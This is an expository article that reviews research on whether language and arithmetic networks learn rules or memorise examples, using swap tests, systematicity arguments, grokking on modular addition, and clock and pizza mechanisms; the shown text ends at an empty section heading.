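# Do language and arithmetic models learn the rule or the examples? Evidence from reordered and recombined inputs

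## What reordering and recombination can show

A neural network that answers sums or interprets sentences may have learned a rule, meaning a procedure that gives the right output for every valid input, including inputs never seen in training. Or it may have stored its training examples and learned to give answers that resemble them. A network could answer familiar questions either way, so researchers change the questions. They may reorder the input, since a system that can add gives 85 for both 27 + 58 and 58 + 27. They may also recombine known parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a study of how networks generalise, gives the example that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Interest in such tests dates from a 1980s dispute over whether the mind could be a neural network, and researchers now run them on large language models.

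### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, the units (words, pieces of words, digits, symbols) that software cuts text into. For each token the network holds a list of numbers, its embedding, and it passes the embeddings of the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for every token that might come next. During training, the software compares these scores with the token that came next and changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, so that the right token would have scored slightly higher. Nobody supplies a rule of addition, and "27 + 58 = 85" is just another string to continue. Small networks in arithmetic experiments train in much the same way, but on far narrower data. In *Grokking* (their word for a sudden rise in held-out accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data), Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) cut each equation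 into five tokens and graded the network only on the answer. A number such as 58 was a single token with no separate digits, so the network could learn about it only from the equations that contained it.

Fine-tuning continues this process on a chosen dataset, changing the weights of a model that has already gone through its main training. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, for instance, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on sets of arithmetic problems, going through each set a hundred times. Experimenters control the fine-tuning data but not the data used in the model's earlier training.

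In-context learning happens when a user puts a few worked examples or facts into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) note in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that any such learning has to work through fixed weights.

Experimenters usually check a trained model with a random test split, in which they set aside some of the data at random, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This scatters the test questions among similar training questions. If 27 + 58 is in the test set, the training set very probably contains 26 + 58 = 84 and 28 + 58 = 86, and a model that takes the midpoint answers 85 without adding digits or carrying. High accuracy on a random split could therefore come from either the rule or interpolation between neighbours. Hu and colleagues found models that scored 100% on a random split but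 failed when a whole block of neighbouring sums was removed from the training data.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates Wittgenstein's point that a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. In its example, a child continues 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111 and can justify this with a rule: the numbers are the roots of a certain polynomial. So no test can rule out every alternative to addition, but an experimenter can rule out a particular one by testing the model on held-out inputs where that alternative would fail.

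### Two definitions

An operation f is commutative if f(a, b) = f(b, a) for every a and b to which it applies. Addition and multiplication are commutative, but subtraction and division are not. The inputs (a, b) and (b, a) form a swapped pair. A single swapped pair with two different answers shows that an operation is not commutative.

For recombination, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, give an exact formulation. A function is compositional if one can compute it by first translating each part of the input separately and then combining the translations. With two parts this reads

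f(c₁, c₂) = g(φ₁(c₁), φ₂(c₂)),

where φ₁ and φ₂ give the parts their meanings and g puts the meanings together. Compositional generalisation is success on combinations that were absent from training, when training did contain every possible value of every part. That last condition keeps the test fair. A learner that has met "brown dog", "black dog" and "black cat" has what it needs for "brown cat"; a learner that has never met "cat" would fail for a reason that has nothing to do with recombination.

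Xu and colleagues also name two weaknesses of such tests. First, the experimenter sees only the model's outputs, not how it produced them. Second, a model with a vast pretraining corpus may have already seen the held-out combination. A model trained on the web, for example, has almost certainly seen "brown cat", even if the experimenter leaves it out of the prompt. Small networks trained from scratch avoid this second problem, which is a good reason to study them even on tasks with little practical use, such as adding small numbers.

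### Three learners and one table

A table of sums fits both definitions. Addition modulo 5 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The table below shows the first number down the side and the second along the top, with six of the 25 cells left blank. The 19 filled cells are the training data, and the six blank cells are the test.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
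|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

A model that only memorises stores the 19 filled cells and can only guess the rest, with a one in five chance of getting each one right.

The swapper is a memoriser that also knows that swapping the operands leaves the result unchanged. It can fill in 0 + 4 from 4 + 0, 1 + 3 from 3 + 1, and 4 + 2 from 2 + 4. It can't work out 2 + 3 or 3 + 2, because both cells are blank, or 4 + 4, because swapping the operands gives 4 + 4 again. The swapper therefore scores three out of six plus any correct guesses, while a learner that adds gets all six.

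The gap between the swapper's and the adder's scores depends entirely on which cells are left blank. If the experimenter had removed exactly one member of each swapped pair and left the diagonal alone, both would have scored 100%. The swapper would have done no better than the memoriser if both members of every chosen pair had been removed. A random split gives a result in between, close to the tie when there is plenty of training data. In a table for the numbers 0 to 96, the size that Power and colleagues used, with 90% of the cells in training, about nine test cells in ten have their swapped twin among the training cells. The swapper would therefore score about 89% on that test without being able to add.

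Counting the possible completions shows the same thing. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to fill the six blanks. Commutativity reduces these to 25, only one of which is addition. It determines 0 + 4, 1 + 3 and 4 + 2, because the reversed sums are already given, but it doesn't determine 4 + 4 or the value shared by 2 + 3 and 3 + 2.

A learner could fill in all six blanks correctly without adding. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, and this table can be solved like one because every number appears exactly once in each row and each column. Row 2 lacks only a 0, so 2 + 3 must be 0. For 4 + 4, the row leaves 1 or 3 and the column leaves 3 or 4, so the answer is 3. The remaining blanks can be filled in the same way, without any notion of quantity. This method would fail if enough cells were missing, which is another reason to care about which cells an experimenter removes and how many.

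### Agreement between the two orders

One direct test for commutativity is to give a model both orders of a sum and check whether the answers agree. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, call the share of swapped pairs with matching answers "symmetric consistency". By design, the measure ignores whether the answers are correct. A model that answers 2 to both 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 therefore scores higher than one that answers 4 and then 2, even though the first model is wrong twice and the second is right once.

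Consistency and correctness are different properties, but high accuracy guarantees high consistency. Both orders of a sum have the same right answer, so a model that gets both right is consistent on that pair. If a model answers a fraction A of the questions correctly, on a test made up of complete swapped pairs, then at most a fraction 2(1 − A) of the pairs can contain an error, and consistency cannot fall below 2A − 1. At 95% accuracy, consistency is at least 90%, however the network computes its answers. Kvinge and colleagues note that a look-up table with perfect accuracy has perfect consistency. They also saw high consistency in networks that had barely begun to train, because those networks gave nearly every question the same wrong answer.

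Kvinge and colleagues compare how often a model gives the same answer when the numbers in a sum are swapped with how often it gives the same answer to two different questions that share a result, such as 1 + 3 and 0 + 4. If swapped pairs agree more often, the model may be treating the swap as special. That would be better evidence than raw consistency, though it would still fall well short of showing that the model adds.

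For addition, failing the swap test on valid inputs shows that a model has not learned the rule, but passing does not show that it has. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) correctly describes obeying the commutative law as a necessary condition for having learned the general rule. A model that obeys the law may have learned almost any symmetric function. For example, a function that always returns 0 passes the test but gets only 5 of the 25 cells above right. The function that returns the larger of the two numbers also passes, and it is right only on the nine cells that involve a zero.

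A bag of words, which represents text by counting the words and discarding their order, also passes tests in which order should make no difference. It represents "1 + 3" and "3 + 1" identically, but it does the same with "1 − 3" and "3 − 1", and with "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". In the last two pairs, the swap should change the answer, and a bag of words cannot give a different one. This suggests pairing any test in which order should make no difference with one in which it should.

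### Networks that cannot fail the swap test

Sometimes the designer of a network has settled the matter before training starts. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, study a small network that looks up an embedding for each number, adds the two embeddings together, and passes only the total on to the layers that produce the answer:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b),

where E_a and E_b are the embeddings and Dec stands for the remaining layers. Adding lists of numbers is itself commutative, so the remaining layers receive exactly the same input for both orders. Such a network gives matching answers with random weights, with trained weights, and with any weights at all. Its success on the swap test shows nothing learned.

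Liu and colleagues do not claim otherwise; they count i + j and j + i as a single sample. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the same type of summing network and keeps only pairs in which a is larger than b, which leaves 6,328 pairs for addition modulo 113. It also trains a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on those pairs. Unlike the summing network, the transformer receives information about order, but the data never include the same pair in reverse, so its accuracy cannot show how it would handle reversed pairs.

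A standard way to build a network that ignores the order of its inputs is to sum them first and transform the result afterwards, a method *Deep Sets* (2017) set out in general form. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) restates the underlying theorem that, when the possible elements are countable, a function on sets ignores order if and only if it can be written as ρ(Σφ(x)), a transformation of a sum of transformed elements. Every order-blind function has this form, including the maximum, so the design gives the network commutativity but leaves it to learn the rest of addition. The network of Liu and colleagues must still learn to arrange its embeddings so that, for example, those for 5 and 9 have the same total as those for 6 and 8. Then a network trained on 6 + 8 also has the answer to 5 + 9. Such a correct answer is evidence of learning because nothing in the architecture forces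 it.

Other architectures build in less symmetry. A transformer starts with the same embedding for a number in every position and adds a signal for position. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations tended to need less training data than similar asymmetric ones. They suspected that this was partly due to the architecture, because a transformer can learn a symmetric function by ignoring the position signal. In a plain feed-forward network with a separate block of inputs for each operand, Kvinge and colleagues point out, the input vectors for the two orders generally have nothing in common, so any agreement between them has to come from training. The same consistency score is therefore stronger evidence of learned symmetry in such a network than in a transformer, and no evidence of it in a summing network.

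### The argument from systematicity

The best-known case for taking rearrangements seriously concerns sentences. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They defended the older "Classical" view that thinking operates on symbols that have parts, much as sentences do. The argument of Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, goes like this:

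1. Understanding language is systematic: whoever can understand one combination of parts can also understand its rearrangements. One does not meet native speakers who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might well have that gap, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest.
2. Thought is systematic as well, because understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses.
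3. This is no accident. A theory that allows for "punctate" minds, with a stock of unrelated thoughts, is wrong about what minds are.
4. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that each part contributes the same meaning to both.
5. Connectionist representations have no such parts. A network may have a node for "a bears relation R to b" and no node for "b bears relation R to a", and nothing in the architecture counts against it.

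They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though a symbol system might still run on one. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks lack compositional mechanisms, they will fail to match people on tasks that demand recombination, but if the networks have those mechanisms, they may merely implement a symbol system.

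Premise 5 drew the most direct reply, from Chalmers (1993) in *Connectionism and compositionality*. He objected that the reasoning behind it would also rule out a network that implements a symbol-processing machine, though everyone agrees that such a network is possible and can handle sentences with parts. He traced the error to the type of network that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, in which each concept has its own fixed place. Such a network can combine concepts only by switching them all on together, so it represents "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" the same way, as a bag of words does. Chalmers pointed to networks that spread a concept over many units and let its pattern vary with its role. In one of these, by Jeffrey Elman, "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce quite different internal states. On this view, a network may behave systematically without symbolic rules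 inside it. Chalmers added that such representations permit compositional meaning but do not guarantee it.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts another objection to premise 4. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbols with parts do not guarantee systematicity either, since one can write a grammar in which "John" may only come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that such grammars exist but reply that these grammars need an extra restriction that someone would have to justify, whereas an ordinary grammar yields the rearrangements by default. That seems a fair defence, but it changes a claim about what must be true into one about which theory is simpler.

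Goodale and Mascarenhas also insist that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could behave systematically, but demanded an explanation of why they would. Take a language with four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stores the four as a list behaves perfectly, but the list doesn't explain why anyone who has three of the sentences should have the fourth. Failure on a behavioural test is therefore more informative in this dispute than success. A model that handles aRb but makes errors on bRa has the gap that premise 5 leads one to expect. A model with a perfect score might still be relying on a very large list.

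*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of how next-word training shapes language models, takes a more modest position that experiments can test. It argues that neural networks can behave compositionally and systematically, but not straightforwardly, so we should expect them to have some difficulty doing so.

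## Addition modulo a prime in small networks

The five-by-five table in the previous section is a small version of the task that Power and colleagues gave their networks. Their tables had 97 rows and 97 columns, so addition modulo 97 gave 9,409 equations. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting embeddings, on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

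Such a network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it can learn the pattern of the addition table but nothing about quantity. Power and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot distinguish addition modulo 96 from multiplication modulo 97 with zero left out, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The same is true of addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 5. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2 to the powers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 5, so multiplying them corresponds to adding their exponents, and 2 × 4 = 3 becomes 1 + 2 = 3.

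### Grokking

The best-known run trained a network on half of the equations for division modulo 97. The network answered almost all of these equations correctly within 1,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). Its accuracy on the held-out equations barely changed for the first 100,000 steps and came close to 100% only at about one million steps, a late rise called grokking.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. On permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the smallest amount of data from which the networks still generalised, removing one more percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other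 training methods. For x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised their training equations but did not generalise, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has found a rule. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay in generalization on images, language and molecules, where no short formula gives the answers, and removed the delay on arithmetic tasks. Evidence for a rule has to come from the network's answers to held-out problems and from its internal computations.

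### What swapping alone would score

Several of the studies below train a network on a random 30% of the pairs modulo 113, or about 3,831 of 12,769 ordered pairs. The swapper from the previous section would score about 30% on the held-out pairs, because about 30% of them appear in reverse in the training set. A plain memoriser would score about 1%. In general, the swapper's score is roughly the share of the table used for training.

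In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a summing network, which by construction gives the same answer for a + b and b + a, on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. The network had fitted the training data by step 1,000, then stayed at about 19.9% accuracy on held-out pairs for thousands of steps and passed 99% at step 33,000. With 97 possible answers, chance is about 1%, so the plateau was well above chance, although Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. The network had probably memorised its training pairs and could answer them in either order, which would give just under 20% on held-out pairs.

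A learner could also answer held-out questions by rearranging the equations it has memorised. For example, if 27 + 58 = 85 modulo 113, then 85 + 55 = 27, because adding 55 undoes adding 58. Rearranging an equation, swapping its operands and reversing all its signs typically produces eleven further equations. A learner that had memorised 30% of the table and could make all these changes would be able to derive the answers to about 1 − 0.7¹¹, or 98%, of the held-out questions. It would have to know which numbers cancel which, so it would have learned a good deal about the structure of addition, but it would still be looking answers up. A held-out score well above 30% therefore rules out a learner that only memorises equations and swaps their operands, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers.

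### The abelian test

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang asked whether a network learns that the order of the inputs doesn't matter before it learns the full rule for addition. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and recorded how often it gave the same prediction for a + b and b + a. They called this the abelian test, since "abelian" means commutative.

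On the training pairs, the test clearly separates a plain memoriser from one that also swaps the inputs. About 30% of these pairs also appear in reverse order in the training data, so a plain memoriser should give the same answer in both orders for about 30% of them. A memoriser that also swaps would do so for all of them.

With standard training, the network did not learn to treat a + b and b + a alike, even for its training pairs, until it grokked. This surprised Tan and Huang, who had expected it to learn order-independence first because that seemed easier. Instead, the network learned order-independence at the same time as it learned to answer the whole table correctly. Agreement between swapped pairs after grokking adds little evidence, since high accuracy guarantees it. The long period before grokking is more informative, because the network had 27 + 58 right and could still get 58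 + 27 wrong.

Tan and Huang then trained the same network with random noise added to its embeddings, with a standard deviation that fell from about 0.5 to 0.4 as training accuracy improved. As soon as this network had fitted its training pairs, it also gave the correct answer when the two numbers in each pair were swapped, which guarantees a held-out score of about 30%. It also generalised earlier than the standard network. Tan and Huang describe the noisy network's accuracy curve as a staircase and leave the explanation to later work. A pause after the network learned to handle swapped pairs would produce one of the steps, but this is only a guess about the cause.

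In a further run, they penalised the network for giving different scores to a + b and b + a. This worked even better than noise, and they concluded that noise helps because it leads the network to learn the commutative law. The penalty run shows that pushing the network to treat a + b and b + a alike speeds up generalisation, but not that noise works the same way, since noise changes much else about training. Also, when the network already has a + b right, the penalty pulls its output for b + a towards the same scores, which is close to training it on the correct answer.

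### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the setup that Tan and Huang later adopted and worked out from the weights how such a network gets its answers. The network turns addition into rotation. Its embedding stores each number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places a on a circle at the angle wa. Going once round the circle returns to the starting point, just as counting to 113 returns to 0.

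To add b, the network has to turn the point for a through a further angle wb. Turning any point (x, y) through an angle θ moves it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ).

Putting in x = cos(wa), y = sin(wa) and θ = wb gives the two formulas that the network uses:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The last layer then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113.

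In the example 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, each unit is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, so 3 lies at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and their sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first formula gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, where 2 lies. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.309, and candidates 0 and 4 score −0.809.

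Exchanging a and b changes neither formula. In the first, each product has the same two factors in the other order. In the second, the same two products are added in the other order. The order-independence follows from the way the network adds, without a separate instruction to ignore order. The same sines and cosines can also compute subtraction, where order matters. The sine of w(a − b) is sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb), and swapping a and b reverses its sign. Modulo 5, for example, 4 − 3 gives 1 and 3 − 4 gives 4.

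With 113 numbers, one circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a little noise could reverse their order. The network therefore used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 1.4, because a wrong answer that scores high on some circles scores low on others.

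Experiments on the network support this account, in addition to the wave-like patterns in its weights. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, whereas removing the other 95% of the frequencies slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output with the cosine formula, which explained 95% of the variation in the scores and gave a lower test error than the network. These results are hard to reconcile with the network relying on a large store of examples. Its method covers only the numbers 0 to 112, each of which needs its own place on the circles, but these are the only valid inputs.

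### How the rule takes over from memory

Nanda and colleagues then looked for the five frequencies earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it gradually came to rely on them. Removing them did more and more damage to its performance on training pairs, although its held-out performance had not yet changed. In the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, the memorised part of its solution faded and held-out accuracy rose sharply.

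This also suggests why Tan and Huang's network failed the abelian test for so long. The angle-adding part gives the same answer in both orders, but the test measures only the network's final output. While the memorised part still outweighed the angle-adding part on unfamiliar inputs, swapping the numbers could change the answer. A network that fails the test during training may therefore have already learned some of the rule.

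Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, because the memorised solution needs larger weights than the circles. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or similar regularisation. Power and colleagues' division run eventually generalised without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

The outcome also depends on settings unrelated to addition. In Manir and Rupa's experiments, four out of five two-layer networks grokked, after delays that ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps even though the runs differed only in their random starting point. None of five four-layer networks grokked within 400,000 steps, but all five did when the researchers widened the layers, raised the learning rate and reduced the weight decay. With settings suited to each, transformers and simpler networks had similar average delays of about 51,000 and 46,000 steps. A network's failure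 on held-out pairs when training stops is therefore weak evidence that networks of its type cannot learn the rule.

### The pizza algorithm

The angle formulas require the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. A transformer can do this with attention, which sets how much each token contributes. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that every token contributed equally, and trained the network on addition modulo 59. The network still reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different method to add them. The paper calls the rotation method the clock and the new one the pizza.

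A pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The cosine in front sets how far the midpoint is from the centre and on which side. Three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5 show the pattern.

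| Pair | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.309 |
| 3 + 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.809 |

The directions 72° and 252° are opposite ends of the same line, and doubling either one leads to 144°, the place of 2. To treat the two ends alike, the network needs absolute values, which its ordinary layers can build easily. The lines cut the disc into slices, hence the name. The final score for a candidate c is approximately

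|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's score multiplied by the distance from the centre.

Here, swapping the two inputs makes no difference from the first step, because the midpoint between two points is the same in either order. But pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle have midpoints close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles stayed at 100%.

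In the pizza network, the score for an answer was almost equally sensitive to small changes in each number's embedding, with a similarity of 99% between the two sensitivities. In the clock network the similarity was 33%, although the order of the numbers affected its answers just as little. Two networks can therefore get identical results on a swap test while processing the operands quite differently. Part of the pizza network's symmetry comes from its fixed attention, which makes it close to a network that sums its inputs.

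Zhong and colleagues could move networks from the pizza to the clock by gradually turning attention up from this fixed state, with a fairly sharp boundary in between. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks add to future study. Some transformers demonstrably learn modular addition by trigonometry, but it would be an overstatement to say that transformers in general do.

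More recent work emphasises what the solutions share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several remainders. On this account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one candidate fits all the frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similarly small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds such frequencies in two-layer networks without attention and traces them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. These findings make the trigonometric account less dependent on one architecture.

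### Adding the swapped pairs to the training data

If networks are slow to learn that swapping the two inputs leaves the answer unchanged, swapped examples can be added to the training data. Park, Kim and Kim (2024) did this for addition modulo 97 in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*. Whenever a training batch contained (a, b), they added (b, a) with the same answer. They counted a network as having grokked if it passed 99% test accuracy within 100,000 steps.

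| Original training pairs | Without swapped pairs | With swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | grokked at step 27,167 | grokked at step 10,171 |
| 4,000 | grokked at step 15,359 | grokked at step 31,699 |
| 3,000 | did not grok (33.5%) | did not grok (53.1%) |

Park and colleagues conclude that the swapped pairs speed up grokking, but their results for addition are inconclusive. With 4,000 pairs, the augmented network took twice as long to grok as the unaugmented one. With 5,000 pairs it was faster on average, but the runs varied widely, with a spread of 28,853 steps around the unaugmented average. Elsewhere in the paper, the same unaugmented task with 5,000 pairs took 11,647 steps on average, hardly more than the augmented runs. The result for multiplication is more favourable, since only the augmented network grokked with 4,000 pairs. For x² + xy + y², which is also symmetric, the swapped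 pairs slowed grokking with 9,000 training pairs and made almost no difference to accuracy with fewer.

The 20-percentage-point gain in the bottom row of the table may not reflect any generalisation. The 3,000 training pairs make up 31.9% of the full addition table, and adding their reversals raises the share to about 53.4%. The paper doesn't make clear which pairs the reported accuracies cover. If they cover the full addition table, the accuracies of 33.5% without the reversals and 53.1% with them are almost what pure memorisation would give. If they cover only pairs outside the original training data, 33.5% is close to what a network would score by memorising the training pairs and giving the same answer when the two numbers are swapped, but 53.1% would need another explanation.

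The same table allows a rough test of whether swapped pairs teach the rule or just supply more examples. A network trained on 3,000 equations and their reversals, about 5,020 distinct equations in all, did not grok, while networks trained on 5,000 randomly chosen equations did. The random equations help more because they contain more distinct sums. Modulo 97 there are 4,753 sums if order is ignored, and 5,000 random equations cover about 3,700 of them, compared with about 2,500 for 3,000 equations and their reversals. Swapped pairs can therefore make up for a network's failure to learn commutativity, but they add no information about sums that are missing in both orders. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers because the comparison rests on very few runs, but the counting argument does not depend on those runs.

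### Operations in which order matters

Researchers have mostly used permutations, the ways of rearranging a row of objects, as a control in which order matters. The operation is to do one permutation and then another. For example, exchanging the first two objects in the row A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while doing the exchanges in the opposite order gives C A B. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, meaning that the operation is associative and every permutation can be undone by a permutation in the set. Of the 14,400 ordered pairs, only 840, or 5.8%, give the same result in both orders. For any other pair, a network that gave the same answer in both orders would get at least one of them wrong.

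Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this table from 50 random starting points, and the networks consistently grokked. Each network had separate embeddings for the left and right permutations, which makes order easy to use. The transformer of Power and colleagues learned the same table without separate embeddings, so they are not essential. Small networks can therefore learn operations where order matters as well as those where it does not, so a general inability to use order does not explain why they give the same answer for a + b and b + a.

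According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks represent each permutation as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, and multiply the two matrices. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle. Two rotations give the same result in either order, which is why the clock is symmetric. The product of two matrices for permutations generally depends on their order, so the same method can give different answers for ab and ba.

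*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the network computes where each object ends up. The combined permutation moves an object from place 1 to place 5 if the first permutation moves it from place 1 to some middle place and the second moves it from there to place 5. A neuron can check this by assigning a number to each middle place, then adding the number for one permutation and subtracting the number for the other. The result is zero if and only if the middle places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the whole permutation. The two inputs play different roles, so swapping them changes the answer.

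*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which trains on 40% of the same table and tests on the remaining 8,640 pairs, states that a network can generalise only by learning the composition rule. This is too strong a claim for partial accuracy, because a network could answer most of the held-out pairs by memorising the training equations and rearranging them. Swapping the inputs doesn't help, but if ab = c, then c combined with the inverse of b gives a. Each equation typically determines five others in this way, so such a network would answer about 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of the held-out pairs. It would be very unlikely to reach the perfect test accuracy of the networks that Stander and colleagues analysed.

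Researchers disagree about how these networks solve the task, which is a reason for caution about evidence from inside networks. Chughtai and colleagues' matrix account explained 84.8% of the variation in their network's scores, and removing the rest did not increase the network's error. Stander and colleagues nevertheless interpreted the same type of network as matching places. They report that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged, even though the model has a single hidden layer and the mathematics of the task is completely known.

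## An invented operation in which only order-independence can be learned

A network that answers 85 to both 27 + 58 and 58 + 27 may have added the numbers each time, without using the fact that their order doesn't matter. In 2024, three researchers in Taiwan designed an experiment to rule this out. They invented an operation with random results, so a model can't calculate them. A model that has learned the result for one ordering of the inputs can work out the result for another only if it has also learned that order makes no difference.

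The researchers used GPT-2's architecture but reset its weights to random values, so that everything the model learned came from their equations. They also made each element a single token.

### Random results

The smallest version has seven elements, 0 to 6, and the main test combines six of them at a time, with repeats allowed and 0 left out. The invented operation, written ⊕, gives each unordered collection a randomly chosen result. For example, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6 gives r₃, and 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6 gives r₅. Both collections add up to 1 modulo 7 but have different results, so being able to add would not help.

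For every collection in the test, the training data contain at least one ordering. In the sample that the researchers published, the training data include

6 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 2 ⊕ 4 = r₃,

and the test contains nine other orderings of the same numbers, such as 4 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 2. A plain memoriser has never stored these and can only guess. The sample uses seven results, so a guess would be right about one time in seven. The training equation is essential, because without it even a perfect grasp of order-independence would not reveal a random result. The model has to learn that order is irrelevant from other collections, which appear in the training sample in as many as ten orderings each.

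This is a harder test than swapping two numbers. The six numbers in the example can be arranged in 360 orders. A learner that could swap only one pair of numbers in the training equation would reach 14 of the other 359 orders, about 4%. To score near 100%, a learner must therefore ignore order much more generally.

The researchers call the property commutativity, but order-independence is more accurate. Reordering a long sum also relies on associativity, which means that the placement of brackets doesn't change the result. Neither property strictly applies to ⊕, because its results are not elements and cannot be combined further.

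### Operations that stop the model from ignoring order everywhere

A model trained only on + and ⊕ could ignore position, as a bag of words does, and still get every reordered question right. To prevent this, the researchers added three operations in which order matters. Two return the first number (◁) and the last number (▷). The third, ⊖, counts the steps on which the next number is not larger than the one before. If the elements are arranged in a circle, these are the steps that reach 0 when moving upwards from one number to the next.

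The model trains on the same sequences of numbers with different operation symbols between them, so it has to use the symbol to decide whether order matters. The training equation above and one of its test orderings give these results:

| Operation | 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 4 | 4, 5, 4, 6, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| + (modulo 7) | 1 | 1 |
| ⊕ | r₃ | r₃ |
| ⊖ | 3 | 2 |
| ◁ (first number) | 6 | 4 |
| ▷ (last number) | 4 | 2 |

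### The identity element

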